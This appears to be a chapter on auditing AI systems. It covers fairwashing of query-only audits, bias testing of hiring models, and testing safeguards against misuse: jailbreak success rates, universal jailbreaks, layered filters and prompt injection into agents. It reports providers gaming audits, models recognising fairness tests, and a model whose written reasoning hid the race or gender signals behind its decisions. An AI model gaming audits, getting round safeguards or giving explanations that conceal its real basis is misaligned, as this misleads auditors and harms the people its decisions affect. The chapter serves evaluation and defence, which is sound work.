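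A company may be able to pass a query-only audit by tampering with very few answers. Suppose a regulator sends a lender's model 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the permitted limit. The lender can pass by changing two answers in one group, which moves that group's approval rate by one percentage point.

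A regulator can't tell from a model's answers alone whether the provider manipulated them to pass a fairness audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if an auditor has only the interface the provider set up for audits, it can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The auditor needs something to compare the answers with.

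An auditor could use cases where it already knows roughly what a competent model would answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this helps only if the auditor keeps that knowledge secret. A provider that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that satisfy both the expectation and the fairness test. Public benchmarks are poor audit questions for the same reason. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

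An auditor can also hide which answers count. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider must answer many more questions than the audit needs. The auditor then retrieves only some of the answers, using a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which ones. Because the provider can't target the audited questions, it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing.

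The auditor also mixes in check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the provider's public service as an ordinary customer. If 20 of 400 questions are checks and the provider can't tell which, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching it if it falsifies two answers and about an 88% chance if it falsifies 40. The protocol needs a regulator with the power to impose it. Godinot and colleagues worked it out for models that give yes-or-no decisions, although they discuss extensions.

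A deployer can help here, because its logs contain answers the provider gave to an ordinary customer. An auditor could resend some of the hospital's old inputs through the official audit channel and look for systematic differences from the logged answers, allowing for model updates and normal variation. None of these methods addresses a model that itself detects a test and behaves differently.

### Necessary or sufficient

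Casper and colleagues conclude from weaknesses like these that black-box audits are insufficient. They add that queries to a complete product can't separate the model from the filters around it, so an auditor may think the model is avoiding harmful output when a filter is blocking it. A model can also pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. When an auditor does find a fault, queries reveal little about its cause. The developer can train the model on the failing examples, but this may leave the underlying problem in place.

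Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's design without its weights, any of which can reveal bad practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread more angry and misleading posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made it justify the weighting. But developers can produce very different models from the same data or the same procedure, so an auditor who wants to know how a particular model behaves has to examine that model. Querying it is the least intrusive way to do this, since it exposes neither trade secrets nor personal data. Auditors can also use the same test on models with quite different internals.

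These positions are compatible, because something can be necessary without being enough. An earlier essay by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, went further, claiming that "in many cases, black-box access is more than enough" and comparing it to crash-testing a car. By 2024, Cen and Alur said that black-box access does not suffice in every context and can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They added that white-box and grey-box methods may be better for working out how to fix a fault. Casper and colleagues recommend using information about how a developer built a model to supplement testing, not replace it.

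Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, and they worry about leaks and cost. Casper and colleagues think that secure premises and restricted interfaces can contain the risk of leaks, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) also recommends giving regulators more than black-box access. Its experiments, on models that make predictions from tables of data, indicate that a provider with a large, flexible model can game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy.

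Whether queries are enough depends on the claim an auditor wants to make. A large random sample of queries is good evidence of a model's average failure rate in ordinary use, and access to the weights would add little. But Casper and colleagues are right that queries are not enough to show that no attacker can make the model fail.

Black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the provider answers auditors and customers alike. Cen and Alur say the match is guaranteed, but they also list manipulation among the problems still to solve. Their main argument doesn't favour black-box over white-box access, since an evaluator with the weights is also examining the model itself. But an evaluator who studies weights on a developer's premises can't tell from them what the public service is running. To compare the two, the evaluator has to query the service, preferably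 from an account the developer doesn't recognise.

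## Testing for bias

An employer can check its hiring software for bias by comparing what happened to real applicants from different groups. Anyone with API access to the model can also test it by submitting invented applications that differ only in a name or some other trait. The two checks can give different results, and neither shows why a model favours one group.

### Counting outcomes

A **disparity in outcomes** is a difference in how often groups get a favourable result. The usual measure in American employment law is the **impact ratio**, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer interviews 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and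 Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) explains that the employer then has to show that its selection procedure is job-related and necessary for the business.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. Suppose there were 40 men and 40 women, so that 24 men and 18 women got interviews. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a gap:

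z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.60 × 0.40/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.15 / 0.110 ≈ 1.4

By convention, a z below about 2 is too small to rule out chance. If men and women had the same prospects, a gap at least this wide would appear about 17% of the time. With 400 applicants in each group and the same percentages, z is about 4.3, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

Conversely, the four-fifths rule can miss a gap that is almost certainly real when the employer is very large. With 10,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 60% and 57%, z is again about 4.3, but the impact ratio is 0.95, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

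The result also depends on which part of the hiring process the auditor measures. If women pass screening at 0.90 times men's rate and interviews at 0.85 times men's rate, each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, below the rule's 0.80 threshold. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that regulations don't make clear which stage matters.

Most of the numbers in these calculations come from the deployer. Take the hiring model that scored older applicants six points too low. Suppose younger applicants average 70 points and older ones 64, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The impact ratio then depends heavily on the lowest score that earns an interview.

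| Lowest score interviewed | Younger applicants interviewed | Older applicants interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 92% | 0.94 |
| 60 | 84% | 66% | 0.78 |
| 70 | 50% | 27% | 0.55 |
| 80 | 16% | 5% | 0.35 |

An outsider with API access could discover the six-point gap but would not know which row applied. The employer knows its own threshold, who applied and whom it hired. It can also see whether recruiters overrule the scores, which they may seldom do. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favored candidates of some races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

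Employers don't always have the data they need to test for bias. In addition to the missing records of age or race already discussed, Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control some of the applicant data and aren't obliged to share it. Even complete records aren't enough to distinguish bias from a real difference in qualifications between the groups who happened to apply.

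### Changing one thing at a time

Paired tests avoid that last difficulty. The tester writes two applications identical except for one trait and compares the responses. Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

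The tester invents the applicants, so no one's personal records are needed and the qualifications match by design. The test examines only the model's outputs, so API access is enough if the supplier allows testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school whose licence for an AI product would have forbidden any "test or review" of it. The supplier dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts allow them to test.

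Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired test on 14 models through commercial APIs. They took 6,006 real job adverts, wrote four pairs of applicants for each, and asked every model whether to call each applicant, yes or no. Only the pairs that got different answers are informative. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, the White-sounding name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name alone in 443. If names made no difference, the disagreements would split about evenly, like coin tosses, so

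z = (953 − 443) / √(953 + 443) ≈ 13.6

Chance can't explain that. The gap itself is modest, at 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points.

The other 13 models all came out in 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White-sounding names. Seven clearly favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that developers' later training against bias overshot and has since moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the panel includes only one model from 2023, and queries can't show what changed in training, though the developers' own records could.

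Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check whether their method could detect them. It recovered a large disparity almost exactly but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero, so their result rules out large effects better than small ones.

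When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models candidates who differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may show only that the applications were otherwise identical. When the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. The order of the list affected the rankings at least as much as race did, so an auditor who always put one group first could have mistaken the effect of order for bias.

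It can also be hard to create pairs that differ in only one trait. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tried to do this automatically. To test for age bias, the method added jobs from twenty years ago to a résumé or shortened a career to three years. None of the results were acceptable, because these edits also change how much experience the applicant has. Changing only the graduation year has a similar flaw. Someone who graduated in 1989 but lists the same ten years of work as a 2015 graduate seems to have a long gap in employment, and an employer might reject them for that.

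Names are a cleaner signal but a narrow one, because a model that ignores them may still respond to dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models have made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

### Bias that a simple test missed

Many employers will try to prevent bias by telling the model not to discriminate, which works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether it still works when the prompt looks more like one a company would use.

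Karvonen and Marks took real IT résumés, gave them names that signalled race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates were under two percentage points for the four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a passage about its culture from its public careers page. Adding Meta's details widened Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading commercial models of the time, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

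Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gaps reached 12 points across the settings. Any bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. It persisted at a similar size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

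The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer reviewing those explanations one at a time would have found no sign of bias.

Newer work gives some support to these findings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) repeated the exercise with Japanese résumés and company descriptions. All five models favoured women, and an instruction to disregard names and gender did not remove the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found no bias, but this may be because they deliberately used minimal prompts, since Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in simple settings. Today's models may not have the same gaps as those of 2025, but employers still need to run paired tests on their own prompts, with their own job adverts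 and instructions, and they already have the access to do so.

### Correcting the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing activations, a network's intermediate values. The method assumes that a model represents race or gender roughly as a position along a line, and it has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group.
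2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Whenever the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to that midpoint.

For an activation v, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction u, which has length 1. Suppose the White-named group averages 6 on this line and the Black-named group 2, so b is 4. A résumé at 5.5 is 1.5 too high, and the edit subtracts 1.5 along u. One at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end at 4, while everything the activations encode at right angles to u stays as it was. Karvonen and Marks repeat the edit for race and gender, at every layer of the network and for every token.

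In the realistic settings, the correction usually reduced the gaps to below one percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, even though the directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This makes it more likely that the correction changed the model's representation of race, not just its response to certain names. The correction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

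The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, it didn't include age, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared ways of switching the gender encoded inside an older open-weight model, Llama-2-7B. Before any change, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender 78% of the time. The most effective method cut this to 63% but lost some of the information about people's professions. With the other methods, the figure was 89% or higher. A model could therefore write as though it had changed the gender while still encoding the original, which might influence some other decision.

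Anyone who runs an open-weight model and has the skill can make this kind of correction. A customer who uses GPT-4o through an API can't, because the activations stay on OpenAI's servers. The customer could remove names from applications instead, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which nine open-weight models inferred demographic identity from résumés with the identifying details removed.

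The edit also doesn't show where the bias came from. It may arise only when parts from different companies interact, such as a résumé reader, a ranking model and the employer's cut-off. If every company logged what its part did with the same 1,000 applicants, an auditor could follow them through the system and see at which step the groups' results diverged. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore go too far in arguing that, because no single company sees enough of such a system, nobody could audit it even if every company cooperated fully. The auditor might still need a part's weights or training data to find out why it behaved as it did. The practical obstacles are that suppliers treat their methods as trade secrets, may not keep old versions, and have no obligation to coordinate repairs.

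### New York's audit law

Since July 5, 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated tools they use in hiring (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). The employer must get the audit before first using the tool and every year afterwards, publish a summary, and notify candidates. Unlike Colorado's newer law, Local Law 144 gives the vendor no duties. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can refuse to take part in the audit by citing trade secrets.

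The result of a bias test can depend on whose records it uses. An employer with 40 applicants in each group can't distinguish a ratio of 0.75 between the groups' interview rates from chance. A vendor that pools data from ten such employers has 400 applicants in each group, which is enough to do so. But pooled data can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose nine employers interview half of each group, while the tenth interviews 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The pooled rates are 51% and 48%, a ratio of 0.94, which looks acceptable. At the tenth employer the ratio is 0.50, and its own 80 applicants are enough to show that this is unlikely to be chance (z is about 2.8). A sensible audit would use the vendor's pooled data to test the tool and each employer's records to test how that employer uses it.

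Sharma and Molamohammadi report that *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, found only 5% of employers posting the required reports. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, since an employer that uses no covered tool needs no audit. But outsiders can't see what software a company's recruiters use, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

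Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 published audits that found missing demographic data, opaque methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits reported the make-up of the group that advanced, which is little help in judging whether the tool filtered out qualified people from one group more than another. The law also sets no minimum acceptable impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

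Local Law 144 remains in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it inadequate. Because the city has barely tested how employers would respond to enforcement, the law's record is weak evidence against giving them the audit duty. It is better evidence that an employer's duty to audit needs a matching duty on the vendor to cooperate.

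### Suing the vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* may settle whether American discrimination law applies directly to the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks used the same college in their experiment, and their models favoured applicants connected with it. We can infer little about Workday from this, because its tools are different software, but the experiment does show that a college can signal race.

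In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers have handed it functions they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. She allowed the claim that Workday's tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She based her decision on what the software allegedly does in the hiring process, not on whether Workday or its customers could better inspect the model.

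Lin's latest substantive ruling, on June 22, 2026, mostly went against Workday. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screened out people with disabilities based on indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds and, as HR Dive reports, a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures in its own hiring. These decisions settle which claims may proceed. The court has not found that Workday's tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did, saying it tests them rigorously.

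The plaintiffs, who asked for class status in September, allege that Workday trained its tools on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past hiring patterns. Workday disputes this. Paired tests could not settle the question, because answering it requires access to the company's training data and records.

Bot Mutiny reports that Workday also makes a statistical argument: the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing with or without the feature. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and about 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. It would be more useful to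 compare impact ratios at employers that used the feature with those at employers that didn't, adjusting for differences in jobs and applicants. Workday's systems hold much of the data needed for this, though the plaintiffs' expert received no ages.

Differences between employers need not defeat such a case. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, in Mealey's, reports that Lin let the age claim go forward as a group in 2025. She reasoned that if a single policy exists and statistics can prove its net effect, the effect may still be larger at some employers than at others, or absent at a few. The pooled figures therefore matter most for a claim against the vendor, but they could conceal a ratio of 0.50 at an individual employer, which only that employer's own records would show.

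## Testing safeguards against misuse

Safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm, for example by getting its help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Evaluators test safeguards by acting as attackers, so their results depend on how much time, skill and access they have.

### The layers of a hosted service

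Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. On a well-defended service, a filter may block the question before the model reads it. If the question gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, another filter may stop the answer before the user sees it. These filters are often smaller AI models, called classifiers, that sort text into harmful and harmless. The company can also look for patterns of misuse across a customer's conversations and close the account.

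OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts the company considers risky.

| Layer | Who can change it on a hosted service | Who can change it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer; a modifier's fine-tuning may weaken them | Anyone with the weights |
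| Input and output filters | The developer; a deployer can add its own | Whoever runs the copy |
| Account monitoring | The developer for its customers, the deployer for its own users | Whoever runs the copy, if it has accounts at all |
| Instructions, connected tools and permissions | Mostly the deployer | Whoever runs the copy |

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at several conversations together. The developer can look for it in all the traffic to its own service, but a deployer may send thousands of people's requests through a single account. Unless the deployer passes on an identifier for each person, the deployer has to do part of the monitoring itself.

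A test of the model alone may give a very different result from a test of the whole service. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the production filters off, and it notes that they measure only one layer. On the cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. An attacker on the public service would also have to get past the filters.

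Testing a model separately from its filters shows which one needs repair. Suppose evaluators send 10,000 jailbreak attempts to each of two services and get 100 harmful answers from each. With the filters off, the first model gives 5,000 harmful answers, so its filters were stopping 98% of them. The second gives only 200, so its filters were stopping half. The first developer should retrain its model and the second should improve its filters, but an evaluator who could query only the complete services would see a 1% failure rate for both.

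Evaluators need the developer's help to make this comparison. Charnock and colleagues describe switching off the classifiers and querying a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They count this as black-box access because the evaluator still only sends queries, but ordinary customers don't have it.

Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested layers gives the wrong overall rate if the layers' failures are related. If the model fails on 10% of attacks and the filters miss 10%, the service fails on 1% only when the two failures are unrelated, and on 10% when the same attacks defeat both.

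### What a success rate leaves out

The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts that get the harmful help the attacker wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figures for help with chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

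Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Chance of a success if p = 1.4% | Chance of a success if p = 5.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the table suggests. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against automated attackers that adapt to its answers, and reports the result for each limit on the number of attempts. With a limit of 50, the model passes only if all 50 attempts fail.

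Account monitoring limits that budget. Suppose 1.4% of attempts succeed, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of a success before the ban is then

0.014 / (0.014 + 0.986 × 0.05) ≈ 22%

An attacker with ten accounts would have a 92% chance, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open new ones.

However, one harmful answer may not be enough. For biological weapons, OpenAI thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In the example, an attacker has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten successes from one account before it is banned. Evaluators therefore look for **universal jailbreaks**, which an attacker can reuse across a wide range of harmful requests.

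Scores also depend on which attacks are used. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having other models attack earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score badly. This may explain part of the gap between 59% and 91.5%. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

Evaluators need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often attacks succeed, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures, but warned before the model's release that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

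### Testing with more access than an attacker

Evaluators with white-box access can do everything a customer can do with queries, so if skilled evaluators with this access try hard to get harmful help from a model and fail, customers are unlikely to succeed. Testing a model only through queries does not show that it would withstand attackers who have the weights. The amount of testing also matters, since an afternoon with the weights may reveal less than a month of queries.

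A successful attack using white-box access shows the developer where the model is weak, and it matters a great deal if the weights might leak or the developer plans to publish them. It doesn't prove that a hosted service is unsafe, because customers may have no way to repeat the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more access than any real attacker would have when it tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request and disabled account bans so the testers could keep testing.

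The work began in May 2025 and continued through both products' releases that summer. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others concerned gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would not have revealed those gaps.

By the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on the complete system, and it set off many warnings while developing them. If bans had been switched on, OpenAI would probably have caught an attacker doing the same. This is OpenAI's account of tests on its own products, though OpenAI says AISI also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

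### Expert hours and dollars

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. AISI measures safeguards partly by how long experts take to defeat them. It looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. It took 10 minutes to find one in the first model, using an already public weakness. The second model required a new attack that took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

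This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only one pair of models in one of the best-defended areas. Seven hours is also only one working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The measure records whether the model complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. However, AISI found that answers obtained with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

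A model's protection against one kind of misuse is a poor guide to its protection against others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models aren't reliably better defended. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the differences in resistance to how much effort companies put into their defences.

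AISI has continued to break the safeguards of later models. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

FAR.AI measures safeguards by how much it costs to break them. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically, and ran the same attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or cyber. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that was universal in every area cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable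 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find one this way, if any exists.

That estimate is a statistical lower bound. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then by the rule of three at most about 0.3% of such attacks would, so someone drawing them at random should expect to need at least about 330 attempts to find one that works. The bound applies only to attacks from FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, expert-guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search.

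FAR.AI's clean results are therefore compatible with AISI's record. A model can withstand a cheap automated search even if specialists can get past its safeguards with days to study it and help from its developer. Both figures are useful because attackers range from teenagers with little money to well-funded groups.

Government testers normally depend on developers for access to models with safeguards disabled. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI still seems to be giving the institute some access.

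### What a deployer can fix

A business that uses a hosted model cannot retrain it or alter the developer's filters, but it can decide what the model is allowed to do. Suppose the employer from the earlier examples connects its hiring model to email so the model can invite applicants to interviews. An application might contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction from the employer. This is called **prompt injection**, and the victim is often the deployer or its customers.

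In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections placed in outside material, up from 96.23%. If each of 1,000 job applications containing injections independently had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. Only the developer can train the model to resist more injections, but the employer can limit the damage from a successful attack by having a recruiter approve every email and letting the model read only one application at a time.

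The employer should test this arrangement itself, because the developer has never seen the employer's email system. Connecting a model to other software can expose users to attack. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. It first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, then found that they could by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had built both the model and the product around it, so it was able to fix the flaws within one business day.

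Deployers can also reduce misuse by their own users. A hospital that only needs a tool to write consultation notes doesn't have to give staff an open chat box. If testers still get the product to produce dangerous material, the hospital can restrict it further or switch it off, but it has to report the jailbreak to the developer to get the model itself repaired.

### Models that cannot be recalled

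Publishing a model's weights helps safety research by letting anyone inspect the model, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and anyone running a copy can leave out the filters. Whoever released the model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a jailbreak involving its cyber abilities, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company dealt with the jailbreak and restored the model on July 1, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people could have kept using any copies they downloaded before the suspension.

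Hosting a model doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. AISI's experts took about as long to break open-weight models as they did to break the less well-defended hosted ones. But the company hosting a poorly defended model can still strengthen its safeguards.

Safeguard tests on an open-weight model apply mainly to people who run it unchanged. To judge what a determined attacker could do, the developer has to assess how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. The developer's main duty is then to decide whether to publish the weights.

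Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that outside experts reviewed the method instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary equipment and skill. OpenAI still made the decision, but it changed the procedure in response to the experts' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

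The argument for giving this duty to the releaser is that the releaser is the last party that can keep the weights out of an attacker's hands, and it can assess the danger once instead of leaving thousands of downloaders to do so. By Hirschoff and Calabresi's reasoning, that makes it the cheapest cost avoider for harms that depend on the model's basic abilities.

Others would place the duty on modifiers and users. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to plan an attack acts deliberately, and we don't usually blame a toolmaker for every crime committed with its tools. The releaser also can't foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues warn that obligations on the original developer could make the developer too restrictive and leave regulators unable to intervene directly when its precautions fail. If developers stopped publishing weights, a hospital that wants to run a model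 on its own machines to protect patients' privacy would be worse off.

Requiring whoever modifies a model to test its safeguards works well when regulators can find that person or company. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to teach chemistry and sells the result. The company knows what it changed and has the weights, so it can compare the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning. It should have to do so, and to fix or withdraw its version if the safeguards have weakened. But an anonymous attacker won't report test results to a regulator, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter someone planning a mass killing. The decision whether to release the weights may be the last effective precaution against such a person.

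Williams and colleagues divide the duties similarly. They expect that rules will be needed to make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add targeted duties for modifiers that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. In the meantime, they would offer both groups voluntary guidance.

A harder objection is that withholding one model may achieve little. If equally capable weights are already public, an attacker can use those. Even if none are public, AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so others will probably catch up. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

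But a delay can be useful. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws that the new model can find. The strength of the releaser's duty should therefore depend on how much the model adds to what attackers can already get, and on whether anyone is using the delay to prepare. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first, to see what people try to do with it while the developer can still withdraw it.

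## Testing for dangerous capabilities

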